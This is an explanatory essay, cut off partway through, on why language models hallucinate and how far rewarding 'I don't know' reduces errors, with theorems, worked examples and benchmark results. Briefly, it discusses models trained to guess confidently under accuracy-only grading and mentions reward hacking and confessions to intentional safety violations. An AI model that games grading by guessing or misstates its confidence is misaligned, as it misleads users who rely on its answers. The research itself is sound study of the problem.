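# Hallucinations that rewarding "I don't know" cannot remove

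## What is an abstention incentive, and which errors is it meant to remove?

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. These models sometimes present false or unsupported statements as true, without signalling doubt. Such statements are called hallucinations.

An abstention incentive is a scoring rule, an instruction or a training reward under which abstaining scores better than being wrong. To abstain is to decline to answer or to leave out a claim, for example by saying "I don't know" or "the document does not say". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the first author, and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong, when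 it would have been better to abstain.

The best-known case for such incentives comes from Kalai, Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang, who did the work at OpenAI, and Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech. They published the preprint in September 2025. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a revised version with new experiments, appeared in *Nature* in April 2026.

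The paper's account follows the two stages of making a model. In pretraining, developers fit the model to an enormous body of text so that it becomes good at predicting the next word. Post-training is everything they do afterwards to turn this autocomplete system into a useful assistant, such as rewarding answers that human raters prefer. The paper argues that pretraining creates hallucinations even when the text contains no errors, and that post-training fails to remove them because the tests that guide it reward guessing.

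### Why pretraining produces falsehoods

The main mathematical result is that if a pretrained model is bad at judging whether a text is valid, it must also be bad at writing valid text.

Take all the plausible texts in some domain and sort them into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. Then make up a test. Half of its items come from the training text, which is valid by assumption, and half are errors picked at random from E. The task is to label each item. Any language model can do this job, because it assigns a probability to every text: label a text valid if its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and label it an error otherwise. The theorem is then

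$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here err is the probability that the model writes an erroneous text, and err_iiv ("is it valid") is the share of test items the model labels wrongly. δ is the gap between the total probability the model gives to texts above the cut-off and their total probability in the training text.

The proof has two cases. In the first, the model labels an error as valid. It must then assign that error a probability above 1/|E|, so it writes the error at least that often, while the error makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test. This gives the factor of two. In the second case, the model rejects valid texts because it assigns them low probabilities. If δ is small, the model writes low-probability texts about as often as they occur in the training data. At most |V| of those texts are valid, and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|,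 so these valid texts make up at most |V|/|E| of what the model writes. The rest of its low-probability output must be false.

If a birthday never occurs in the training data, nothing distinguishes the right date from the wrong ones. Labelling a date as valid or invalid is then no better than a coin toss, so err_iiv is close to one half and twice err_iiv is close to one. The correction |V|/|E| is only 2/364, because there are two valid responses (the right date and "I don't know") and 364 wrong dates. The bound therefore implies that a model with small δ will almost always err on such questions.

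In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk with the same title as the preprint, Vempala raised the objection that a model could avoid hallucinating by always outputting "I don't know". But such a model would have a large δ. It would predict its training text very badly, and pretraining pushes models away from that. The preprint shows that if δ is not zero, training could still improve the model's predictions simply by scaling the probabilities of the texts above the cut-off up or down.

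The paper describes the theorem's δ as a weak form of calibration. Calibration ordinarily means that confidence matches accuracy, so a model is calibrated if the answers it gives at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. δ concerns something narrower, the probability with which the model writes certain texts. The difference matters because the *Nature* article says that a well-behaved model should be poorly calibrated, meaning that it should depart from its training text by abstaining where that text would have supplied a date. Such a model can still be calibrated in the ordinary sense.

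A second theorem gives a lower bound on how often a pretrained model hallucinates about arbitrary facts, meaning facts that follow no pattern, like birthdays. The bound is roughly the share of those facts that are singletons, which appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthday facts are singletons, the model should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthday facts. The reasoning builds on an estimator by Alan Turing. If a fifth of the items in a sample occurred only once, about a fifth of future draws will be items that never appeared in the sample, and a model can only guess about those.

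The full statement, which holds with a probability of at least 99% for N training examples, subtracts some corrections:

$$\text{err} \;\geq\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where sr is the singleton share and |E_c| is the number of wrong answers to question c. With 100 million examples, the corrections (leaving δ aside) take the 20% of the birthday example down to about 18%. With one million they take it down to about 8%, so the bound has real force only for large collections. It is also close to the best possible. The authors construct a learner that memorises every fact it has seen and picks at random among the possible answers to the rest, and its error rate is only slightly below the singleton share.

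Adding more "I don't know" to the training text does not change this. The theorem holds for any amount of it, and a model that matches its training text will produce "I don't know" about as often as it appears there, but not only for facts the model lacks.

Some experimental evidence supports this. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) trained very simple models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 film facts at a time, and varied the share of facts that occurred once. As that share rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. The slope of one half is compatible with the bound because miscalibration also rose with the share. They found the same positive relationship in fine-tuned transformers, the type of network behind current language models. *PhantomBench* (2026), a benchmark built on concepts that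 do not exist, is consistent with these results, since models behaved on the invented concepts much as they did on rare real ones.

All of this concerns pretrained models. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that hallucination is not inevitable in general. Its simple counterexample is a database of questions and answers joined to a calculator, which outputs "I don't know" to anything the two can't answer.

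### Why guessing pays

According to the preprint, hallucinations persist after post-training because of how models are graded. Most benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare models, give one point for a right answer and zero for anything else, including "I don't know". Under that rule, abstaining never gives the highest expected score, whatever the model's beliefs. An abstention always scores zero. Some possible answer is correct, and there are finitely many of them, so at least one has a probability above zero of being correct and therefore an expected score above zero. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language companion to the preprint, gives the example of guessing a birthday: a random date has a 1-in-365 chance of earning the point, while "I don't know" has none.

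"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, grades responses to real user requests on a ten-point scale, but "I don't know" may still get only 3 or 4 points, while a fair answer containing hallucinations gets 5 or 6. Such grading affects how models rank. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher than GPT-5-mini on accuracy while giving far more wrong answers.

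The theorem about grading is beyond dispute, but the inference from it to actual models is weaker. Developers choose data, methods and finished models partly by benchmark scores, so the scores plausibly push models towards guessing, but neither version of the paper measures how strongly. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name both a lack of capability (the model cannot retrieve the fact) and a bad incentive (it gets no reward for abstaining) as causes, but do not separate them empirically. If lack of capability causes most errors of some kind, better grading can at best turn those wrong answers into abstentions.

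### The open rubric

The proposed fix is to penalise errors and tell the model how large the penalty is. The *Nature* article calls a question presented with its scoring an "open rubric" question.

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and an error costs L points. A model whose answer has probability p of being right can expect p − (1 − p)L points from giving it. This is more than zero exactly when

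$$p > t = \frac{L}{1+L}$$

Answering scores better than abstaining when the probability of being right is above t, the confidence threshold. A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 1/2, a penalty of 3 gives 3/4, and a penalty of 9 gives 9/10. (The preprint mistakenly prints a penalty of 2 beside the 75% threshold.) With no penalty, the threshold is zero and the rule is ordinary accuracy. The table gives the expected score from answering at three levels of confidence. Where that score is negative, abstaining is better.

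| Penalty L | Threshold t | 60% confident | 80% confident | 95% confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 0.90 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

Giving an abstention a credit of t and an error zero creates the same incentives without negative marks. The paper's experiments use this version because its authors find it easier to understand. If abstaining earns 75% credit, answering is better when the answer is more than 75% likely to be right.

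Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea. Several Indian entrance exams use them, and the American SAT used to. Kalai and colleagues claim two additions. The first is to state the penalty in the question. The right penalty depends on the situation (a made-up acronym does less harm than a made-up capacity limit for an elevator), and a model that has no information about the stakes cannot adjust to them. When the penalty is hidden, its size determines whether a cautious or a bold model scores best. When it is stated, one model can score best at every penalty level, by guessing when errors carry no penalty and abstaining when the penalty is high. The second addition is to build the penalty into the benchmarks that developers already compete on, because, they argue, separate hallucination tests have little influence.

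One acknowledged limitation is that real users rarely state a threshold, so good behaviour under open rubrics may not carry over to everyday use. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) lists several training methods that already use a three-way reward for right answers, abstentions and errors, while evaluation still scores answers only as right or wrong.

### Errors with other causes

The authors do not attribute every hallucination to missing facts and bad grading. The preprint has the fullest list of other causes.

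Some errors occur because a model is poorly suited to its task. The paper's example is the trigram model, an older design that predicts each word from the two before it. This model sees only "out of" when it has to finish both "She lost it and was completely out of…" and "He lost it and was completely out of…", so it must choose wrongly between "her mind" and "his mind" at least half the time, however much text it trains on. The paper puts failures at counting letters in the same category, and suggests that poor fit may also explain invented book and article references.

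Other problems are too hard to compute. For example, no amount of training lets a model decrypt a securely encrypted message without the key. Abstaining is a valid response here, but *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) shows that, for certain problems that no algorithm can solve, a system can avoid hallucinating only by sharply restricting which questions it answers.

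Prompts may also differ from anything in the training text, as in the preprint's example of asking whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier. Models also reproduce falsehoods from the training text, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, though post-training removes some of these errors.

An abstention incentive changes what a model does when it is uncertain, but does not act directly on any of these causes. It is therefore best suited to removing guessing errors, in which the model doesn't know the answer, has low confidence, and answers wrongly. Kalai's birthday is a good example, because three attempts gave three different dates, as one would expect from guessing.

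*Incentives or Ontology?*, a rebuttal from December 2025, argues that the incentive cannot work reliably even there, because a language model has no mechanism for detecting that a statement lacks grounding and so cannot determine when to abstain. This claim is too strong, since the preprint cites earlier work in which both a model's answers to questions and its internal activity carried information about whether it was right. But the rebuttal is right that detection matters, because a penalty can prevent only the errors that come with some usable sign of doubt.

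Four classes of error look, at least on the surface, unlike guesses about unknown facts:

- Fabricated citations in long answers: a model writing a literature review lists an article, complete with journal and year, that nobody ever wrote.
- Contradictions of supplied context, meaning the documents, data or earlier conversation that come with the request: the contract in the prompt sets a notice period of 30 days, and the model's summary gives 60.
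- Reasoning slips, wrong steps from premises that the model has right: it copies three prices correctly from an invoice and adds them up wrongly.
- Recall failures, wrong answers about facts that the model can reproduce under other conditions: it names a novelist's birthplace correctly in reply to a direct question and puts a different town in a biography.

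## When can rewarding "I don't know" remove an error?

Rewarding "I don't know" changes an answer only if the model's confidence in it is below the threshold t. Above t, the model still answers, so any error remains. The cause of a hallucination therefore matters only through its effect on the model's confidence in the false claim when it answers.

Confidence here means any signal that determines whether a model answers or abstains. It could be the probability the model assigns to its answer, a percentage it states in words, or how consistently it repeats the answer over several attempts. These signals can disagree. In a small test on older models, *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification* (Hintsanen, 2026) blocked answers that varied between attempts or had little overlap with the supplied text. On ten questions with two conflicting sources, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini still answered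 seven when they should have abstained, because they picked one source and stuck to it. These errors looked confident when measured by consistency, but a plain instruction to abstain when the evidence was insufficient stopped all of them.

### What remains above the threshold

The rule of answering only above a fixed confidence is much older than language models. *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) describes the best rule for a pattern-recognition system that may reject an item instead of classifying it, and shows how the system's error rate depends on its reject rate. The system should reject an item when the expected loss from classifying it exceeds the loss from rejecting it. If the loss is 1 for an error and 1 − t for a rejection, the system should answer only when its confidence is above t.

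Later that year, Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, wrote the errors that survive Chow's rule as an integral:

$$E(t) = \int_t^1 (1-w)\,f(w)\,dw$$

Here w is the confidence in the chosen answer and f(w) is the density of answers at that confidence. If the system is perfectly calibrated, the integral adds up the chances of being wrong for all answers above the threshold.

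Even then, a perfectly calibrated model still makes errors. It answers only when its confidence is at least t, so a share of up to 1 − t of its answers can be wrong. At a threshold of 0.75, that is up to a quarter. The share is usually smaller, since many answers have a confidence well above the threshold.

Raising the threshold t removes more errors, but each further error removed takes more right answers with it. A slight rise in t removes answers with a confidence of about t, and a share t of those are right. A slight rise from 0.75 therefore loses about three right answers for each error removed, and a slight rise from 0.95 loses about nineteen. The error curves in *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) show the same diminishing returns.

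Real models are not perfectly calibrated. Let a(w) be the share of answers at confidence w that are actually right. The surviving errors then split into two parts:

$$E(t) = \int_t^1 (1-w)\,f(w)\,dw \;+\; \int_t^1 \big(w-a(w)\big)\,f(w)\,dw$$

The first part is calibrated risk, the errors one should expect at the model's level of confidence. The second is misplaced confidence. Raising the threshold lowers the maximum share of answers that can be wrong through calibrated risk, but it doesn't limit misplaced confidence in this way, because a model can be wrong every time it is 99% sure. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule also stops being optimal when probability estimates contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes of data.

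### A worked example

Suppose a model faces 1,000 questions, which fall into four groups:

| Questions | Confidence | Right | Wrong | Behaviour at t = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 98% | 490 | 10 | answers |
| 100 | 98% | 50 | 50 | answers |
| 200 | 70% | 140 | 60 | abstains |
| 200 | 20% | 40 | 160 | abstains |

With no penalty for errors, the model answers everything and makes 280 errors. A penalty of 3 points per error sets the threshold at 0.75, so the model abstains on the 400 questions in the last two rows. This removes 220 errors, along with 180 correct answers. Under this penalty, the score rises from −120 to 360. But 60 errors remain, so one in ten of the 600 answers the model still gives is wrong.

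Raising t to 0.95 removes none of the 60 errors, because the model is 98% confident in all of them. At this threshold each error is penalized 19 points, so the score falls to −600, which is worse than if the model had answered "I don't know" to every question. A threshold above 0.98 would remove the 60 errors, but the model would then answer "I don't know" to every question.

Ten of the 60 errors come from the 500 questions on which the model's 98% confidence is accurate. These errors are calibrated risk, and anyone who wants the 490 right answers has to accept them. The other 50 errors are misplaced confidence, although two of them would be expected even if the 98% were accurate. They come from the 100 questions on which the model is 98% confident but right only half the time. A harsher rubric can't separate these 100 questions from the other 500, because the model is equally confident on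 both.

### Why calibration is not enough

A developer might try to fix this by recalibrating. Of the 600 answers at 98% confidence, 540 are right, so the developer relabels all 600 as 90% confident to match their accuracy. But at a threshold of 0.75 the model still gives all 600 answers and makes the same 60 errors, and at 0.95 it withholds all 600.

The model lacks discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. If its confidence on the 100 bad questions were 50%, a threshold of 0.75 would remove their 50 errors, but also 50 right answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) gives an extreme example of a model without discrimination, which assigns 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time. This model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't help it decide which questions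 to skip.

*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) proves that the same strategy is best for three kinds of system: one that receives a fixed penalty each time it declines to answer, one that must answer as much as possible while keeping its error rate under a limit, and one that must keep its error rate as low as possible while answering a required share of items. The strategy is to answer the items whose risk of error is below some cut-off. A score that ranks items correctly by risk is therefore enough to build the best rule, even if the scores are wrong as probabilities.

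A single fixed threshold requires even less of the model. In an example from *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), the system answers when the probability is above 0.8, so its decision is the same whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96. An open rubric requires more, because the threshold changes from question to question and the model's confidence has to be on the right side of each one.

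The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for none. Yona and colleagues collected published values for factual questions and found that most lie between 0.70 and 0.85. In one study, the AUROC averaged 0.79 over 30 combinations of model and task, and GPT-4o-mini reached only 0.68 to 0.72 when writing biographies. Most of these figures come from old models, so they are a weak guide to the best current ones.

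To show the effect of such values, they simulated 25,000 answers with nearly perfect calibration, an AUROC of 0.71 and an error rate of 25%. Cutting the error rate to 5% by abstaining meant discarding 52% of the right answers. At an AUROC of 0.85, the loss would still be about 28%, and it would fall below 5% only at 0.95 or more. The 5% error rate is a share of all questions, including those the simulated model skips, so about 12% of the answers it still gives are wrong.

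### Knowledge and doubt

*HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) sorts hallucinations into four types, by whether the model has the knowledge to answer and whether it is uncertain of its answer. The table gives the paper's name for each type and what an abstention incentive can do about it.

| | Doubts (confidence below t) | No doubts (confidence above t) |
|---|---|---|
| **Lacks the knowledge** | "Informed hedging": the model guesses a birthday. The incentive can turn the error into silence. | "Uninformed guess": the model repeats a misconception from its training text. The error stays. |
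| **Has the knowledge** | "Hesitation": the model knows the birthplace but wavers and gives another town. The incentive can turn the error into silence. | "Certainty misalignment": the model knows the birthplace but gives another town without wavering. The error stays. |

In this scheme, an "uninformed guess" is a confident error, so the guessing errors that Kalai and colleagues describe belong under "informed hedging".

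A model may still be uncertain when it makes an error despite having the knowledge to answer correctly, and in a study by Simhi and colleagues it usually was. They counted a model as having the knowledge if it answered a question correctly in six attempts out of six, then varied the prompt until some of those answers became wrong. Only 9% to 43% of the resulting errors came with high certainty, depending on the model, the dataset and the measure of certainty. Their threshold for high certainty was the value that best separated right answers from wrong ones, which need not match the threshold of any particular rubric. The models were also fairly small (7 to 27 billion parameters).

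So "not a guess about an unknown fact" and "beyond abstention incentives" are different properties. The first rules out one cell of the table, and the second describes a column. Rewarding "I don't know" may remove a recall failure or a reasoning slip even though the model had what it needed to be right. It also won't necessarily remove every error about a fact the model lacks, since a model that has absorbed a popular myth may have no doubts about it.

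In the left-hand column, the incentive leads the model to abstain in both rows, but abstaining is worth less in the second. In the first row the model doesn't have the fact, so abstaining is the best it can do without outside help. In the second it does have the fact, so abstaining loses a right answer that another prompt might have produced. Abstaining never adds right answers, and in the worked example it reduces them from 720 to 540. A fall in the hallucination rate therefore doesn't show by itself whether errors became right answers or abstentions.

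When a model with a search tool is unsure, searching can be more useful than saying "I don't know", because it may replace an error with a right answer. Yona and colleagues argue that such a model needs to recognise its own uncertainty to decide when to search, and how much to trust what it finds when that conflicts with what it has learned.

### The case that models lack discrimination

Yona and Matias of Google Research and Geva of Tel Aviv University published their position paper on short factual questions that a model answers without tools in May 2026. They explicitly leave aside contradictions of source text, reasoning errors and long-form writing, so of the four classes, their argument applies most directly to recall failures.

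They say that putting more facts into a model can reduce factual errors, and so can making it better at telling which facts it has. They think most of the progress so far has come from the first approach. They conjecture that the second is inherently hard, because the information that would separate truths from errors is often missing even from the model's internal activity.

Besides the AUROC figures, they point to results on SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions. Most leading models rarely decline to answer and make many errors, while those that often decline lose many right answers, and no model combines high accuracy with few errors. They also cite the poor record of probes, classifiers trained on a model's internal activity to detect false statements, which tend to fail on unfamiliar kinds of data. Extended reasoning also often increases hallucination, which they attribute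 to training that favours finishing an answer over abstaining when the model can't tell which is appropriate.

Joglekar and colleagues reportedly showed in 2025 that training can get models to confess to intentional safety violations, but that this ability did not carry over to hallucinations. Yona and colleagues conclude that a developer can't train a model to report errors that it does not internally represent. A model that confidently gets a date wrong may have no internal record of the error, unlike a model that breaks a rule on purpose.

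That reading is plausible, but the evidence is limited. A skill learned on one kind of fault did not extend to another, which leaves open whether training directly on hallucinations would work. The SimpleQA Verified results have a similar weakness. If developers have mostly rewarded accuracy, we would expect no model to combine high accuracy with few errors, whether or not models could be trained to do so.

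Their own proposal is "faithful uncertainty", which means that the wording of an answer should match the model's internal confidence. They measure this confidence by asking the question k times and subtracting the share of replies that contradict the answer from one. In the worked example, the model would hedge its 200 answers at 70% confidence instead of withholding them. It would keep the 140 right answers, and the 60 wrong ones would come with a warning.

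Hedging doesn't help with the 60 errors at 98% confidence. Yona and colleagues call such confident errors "honest mistakes" and write that only continuing to expand the model's knowledge can address them. This can't be right for all of them, since adding a fact is not an obvious remedy where the model already has it and confidently states something else.

### Could better incentives train better self-monitoring?

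Changing the scoring may also change a model's confidence, which we have so far treated as fixed. If developers trained models under scoring that gave no credit for recognising their own errors, that scoring may be why the models are poor at telling errors from correct answers. Better scoring might lower a model's confidence in its errors enough to bring them below the threshold.

Yona and colleagues discuss a related objection, that models already represent the truth internally and researchers only need better probes to extract it. They reply that this would require a single representation of truth covering the whole long tail of rare facts, and they doubt one exists. Their reply concerns extracting an existing signal, and applies less to whether training could create a stronger one.

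In theory, abstention incentives do reward accurate confidence. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, proved a general result that a simple case illustrates. Suppose a model states a confidence c, and a grader treats it as answering under every rubric with a threshold below c and abstaining under the rest. The grader then adds up the scores, giving threshold t a weight of 2(1 − t). A right answer earns

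$$\int_0^c 2(1-t)\,dt = 2c - c^2$$

and a wrong one loses

$$\int_0^c 2(1-t)\,\frac{t}{1-t}\,dt = c^2.$$

If the real probability of being right is p, the expected score is p(2c − c²) − (1 − p)c² = 2pc − c². This is highest at c = p, so the model scores best by stating the true probability. The maximum score is p², so the model also gains from being right more often.

Tan and colleagues tried rewards of this kind on three small models. Training on correctness alone left the models overconfident. In their main example, on mathematics problems, the reward above gave well-calibrated confidence with little loss of accuracy (31.2% on the hard problems, against 32.3% for correctness alone). But doubling the weight on the confidence penalty reduced accuracy from 20.3% to 9.6% on hard questions with some of the source documents removed. With the doubled weight, a model unsure of its answer could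 score better by giving a wrong one with near-zero confidence. The drop was proportionally largest on the hardest questions. *CalibraRL* (2026) also reports better calibration from a confidence-based reward, for models of 7 and 8 billion parameters that answer from retrieved documents.

These results mainly concern calibration, and improving it would not help with the 50 errors in the worked example. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, tested discrimination separately on the model Qwen3-14B. They first asked the model whether each of its own answers was true, then recalibrated the score this produced. On the trivia dataset TriviaQA, recalibration cut the Brier score (the average squared error of the probabilities) from 0.314 to 0.189. The AUROC stayed at 0.779 because rescaling does not change the order of the answers.

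They then trained an add-on to the same model to judge answers, using 8,000 examples marked right or wrong. This raised the AUROC to 0.852. At thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, the share of questions answered rose from 20.2% to 30.9% on average, while the error rate among the answers fell from 23.0% to 14.5%. Rescaling the original score with the same 8,000 labels gave no such gain, so the add-on must have used information about the questions and answers that the original score did not reflect.

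This counts against the strongest form of the claim that the signal is missing. But at 0.85, the simulation by Yona and colleagues still loses about 28% of right answers to reach its target.

The add-on learned from labels that marked each answer as right or wrong, so the gain did not come from rewarding abstention either. Terven and colleagues also trained the answering model itself with a reward that favored abstaining over answering wrongly. They tested three changes to that training, including matching the penalty to the threshold in the prompt, but none consistently improved the results across three runs.

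They point out that this training can teach the model to say "I don't know" to a question only if the model sometimes says so already. For each question, the algorithm samples several responses and reinforces those that score above the average of the others. If every response is an answer, changing the threshold shifts all the scores by the same amount, so the same responses are reinforced as before.

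Confident errors are the worst case for such training. If the model gives the same wrong answer every time, all the scores are equal and the question provides no training signal. Improvement then has to come from what the model learns on other questions. Rewarding a stated confidence, as Tan and colleagues did, partly avoids this problem, because the model may state different levels of confidence in the same wrong answer. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that a single fixed penalty also trains the model for only one trade-off between answering and abstaining, and that if errors become more or less harmful, adapting generally requires retraining or another model.

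It therefore matters how well self-monitoring carries over to new questions, and the evidence is discouraging. Terven and colleagues trained and calibrated the add-on on TriviaQA, then applied it to a second set of factual questions called NQ-Open. Its AUROC was again better than the original score's (0.787 against 0.648). But if its confidence had been calibrated, at most about 35% of its answers would have been wrong at a threshold of 0.65, and at most about 15% at 0.85. The error rates were within both limits on TriviaQA, at 16.2% and 11.3%, but reached 45.7% and 33.8% on NQ-Open, where always abstaining would have scored better. These rates are somewhat too high because the automatic grading required an exact match and rejected some valid answers. A partial human review narrowed the shortfall on NQ-Open but did not establish that the add-on did better than always abstaining.

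## How many errors remain when models are told or trained to abstain?

For their *Nature* article, Kalai and colleagues tested several models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, such as in which years the nineteenth-century Mexican leader Santa Anna was vice president. Another model, GPT-4.1, graded each response as right, wrong or no answer.

By default, GPT-5-mini abstained on 63.2% of the questions, got 16.0% right and got 20.8% wrong. When the prompt said that only correct answers earned credit and that it should guess if unsure, it got 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong. Abstaining by default therefore removed about 73% of its errors and about 27% of its right answers.

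GPT-5-mini was fairly good at choosing when to abstain. Only about 9% of the extra answers it gave when told to guess were right, compared with 43% of the answers it gave by default. But about 57% of its default answers were still wrong. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, a model that never answered would have done better.

The default prompt stated no penalty, so GPT-5-mini had no threshold to meet. Its error rate reflects whatever caution OpenAI trained into it, and a different prompt or different training might lower it. The older o4-mini had almost no such caution, abstaining on 2.6% of the questions and getting 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. Its small lead in accuracy over GPT-5-mini reversed when both models had to guess, with GPT-5-mini getting 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%.

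### Telling the model the penalty

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues gave the same questions to four models that were then at or near the frontier but have since been superseded. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, a model's score is its share of right answers minus its share of wrong ones. Stating that penalty in the prompt raised the score from 0.43 to 0.46 for Gemini 3 Pro, from 0.05 to 0.18 for GPT-5, from 0.02 to 0.22 for Grok 4 and from 0.07 to 0.14 for Claude Opus 4.5.

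At stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, which is what a model that always abstains would get. We can work out what this implies about their answers. If C is the share of questions a model gets right and W the share it gets wrong, a negative score means that C − LW < 0, and therefore

$$\frac{W}{C+W} > \frac{1}{1+L}.$$

More than a quarter of the models' answers were wrong when the prompt made answering worthwhile only above 75% confidence, and more than a tenth were wrong when the threshold was 90%. With one exception, the models abstained more at each higher threshold, but they still abstained too little or on the wrong questions.

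### Adding a consistency check

Kalai and colleagues also tried a simple check on the four models. The model answers the question twice, independently, and then judges whether the two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer. Otherwise, it outputs "I don't know".

The article gives scores for this experiment at penalties of 0 and 1 for a wrong answer. The models were not told about either penalty. The first score is the share of right answers, and the second is that share minus the share of wrong answers, so the difference between them is the error rate. The table shows the results before and after adding the check.

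| Model | Right (% of questions) | Wrong (% of questions) | Wrong (% of answers given) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 28 → 9 | 28 → 13 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 44 → 14 | 47 → 25 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 47 → 15 | 49 → 29 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 30 → 20 | 45 → 37 |

The check removed about two thirds of the errors for three of the models, but only a third for Claude Opus 4.5. A likely reason is that Claude was already abstaining on about a third of the questions, while the others abstained on 7% or fewer, so it had probably already withheld many of its less reliable answers.

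Most of the remaining errors are cases where the model gave the same wrong answer twice. Some of these are confident errors, which further attempts would never expose. Others happen by chance, since a model that is equally likely to give either of two wrong answers will repeat the same one half the time. More attempts would catch some of these chance repeats, so the remaining 9% to 20% probably overstates how many errors are stable.

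For two of the models, the check worked better than the instruction. GPT-5 scored 0.28 at a penalty of 1 with the check alone, 0.18 with the stated penalty alone, and 0.30 with both. For Gemini 3 Pro the figures were 0.52, 0.46 and 0.55. Comparing two answers evidently brought out doubts that these models did not act on when the prompt simply told them what an error would cost. (For Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, the two methods came out about equal.)

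### Why SimpleQA favours abstention

SimpleQA is probably the most favourable setting for an abstention incentive. Its questions ask about obscure facts, so a large share of the errors should be guessing errors. Each response also contains a single claim, which the model can withhold without affecting anything else, and the grader can easily recognise an abstention. None of this holds for a long report with fifty claims, or for a calculation that goes wrong at the third step. I therefore expect the same incentive to remove a smaller share of errors in most other settings.

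When questions are about obscure facts, a model can easily cut its errors by abstaining, but making its remaining answers reliable is hard. A model that knows 5% of the answers can remove every error by never answering, and loses only five right answers per hundred questions. To give mostly right answers, though, it has to pick out the five questions it can answer from the other ninety-five.

### Training with a reward for abstaining

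The simplest training method uses the score at a penalty of 1 as the reward, so the threshold is one half. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applied this reward to two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The models were trained on one set of factual questions and tested on that set and three others, with and without retrieved documents. The table gives averages over the four sets, before and after training.

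| Model | Documents | Right (% of questions) | Wrong (% of questions) | Wrong (% of answers given) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | no | 32.1 → 31.0 | 53.1 → 20.5 | 62 → 40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | yes | 37.7 → 44.4 | 54.1 → 18.8 | 59 → 30 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | no | 22.7 → 18.6 | 61.4 → 12.9 | 73 → 41 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | yes | 38.6 → 37.6 | 46.5 → 14.6 | 55 → 28 |

Compared with the untrained model, errors fell by between 61% and 79%, and the loss of right answers looks small. However, this comparison understates the loss, because training on correctness alone would have raised accuracy. Wei and colleagues also trained a version that way, and it got 6 to 10 percentage points more questions right than the version that could earn credit by abstaining. It also got between 48% and 71% of the questions wrong.

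They then varied the reward for abstaining, using Llama with documents on the question set it had trained on. Raising the reward from 0 to 0.5 moves the confidence threshold for answering from 0.5 to 0.75. This cut errors from 19.4% to 15.8% of questions, but right answers fell from 56.6% to 50.5%. After the first large drop in errors, the model thus lost almost two right answers for each further error removed. About 63% of the answers it stopped giving were right, roughly as expected for answers with a confidence between the two thresholds. Among the answers it still gave, the share that were wrong fell only from 26% to 24%.

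Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, trained models on both short and long answers. For short questions they used a milder reward of 1 for a right answer, 0.1 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer, so a model should answer whenever it is more than 10% confident. On SimpleQA, the errors of Qwen3-4B fell from 70.6% to 13.0% of questions, but its right answers also fell, from 2.7% to 1.8%, so about 88% of the answers it still gave were wrong. On the easier TriviaQA, errors fell from 65.9% to 28.9% and right answers rose from 33.7% to 45.4%.

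The other model they trained, MiMo-7B, learned to abstain much faster than it learned to answer correctly. Its error rate on TriviaQA dropped steeply in the first 40 steps of training, while its accuracy barely rose. Most of the gain in accuracy came later.

### Training the model to state its confidence

Another approach is to have the model answer every question but train it to report its confidence accurately. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) used the reward for stated confidence derived in the previous section to train Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several supplied paragraphs.

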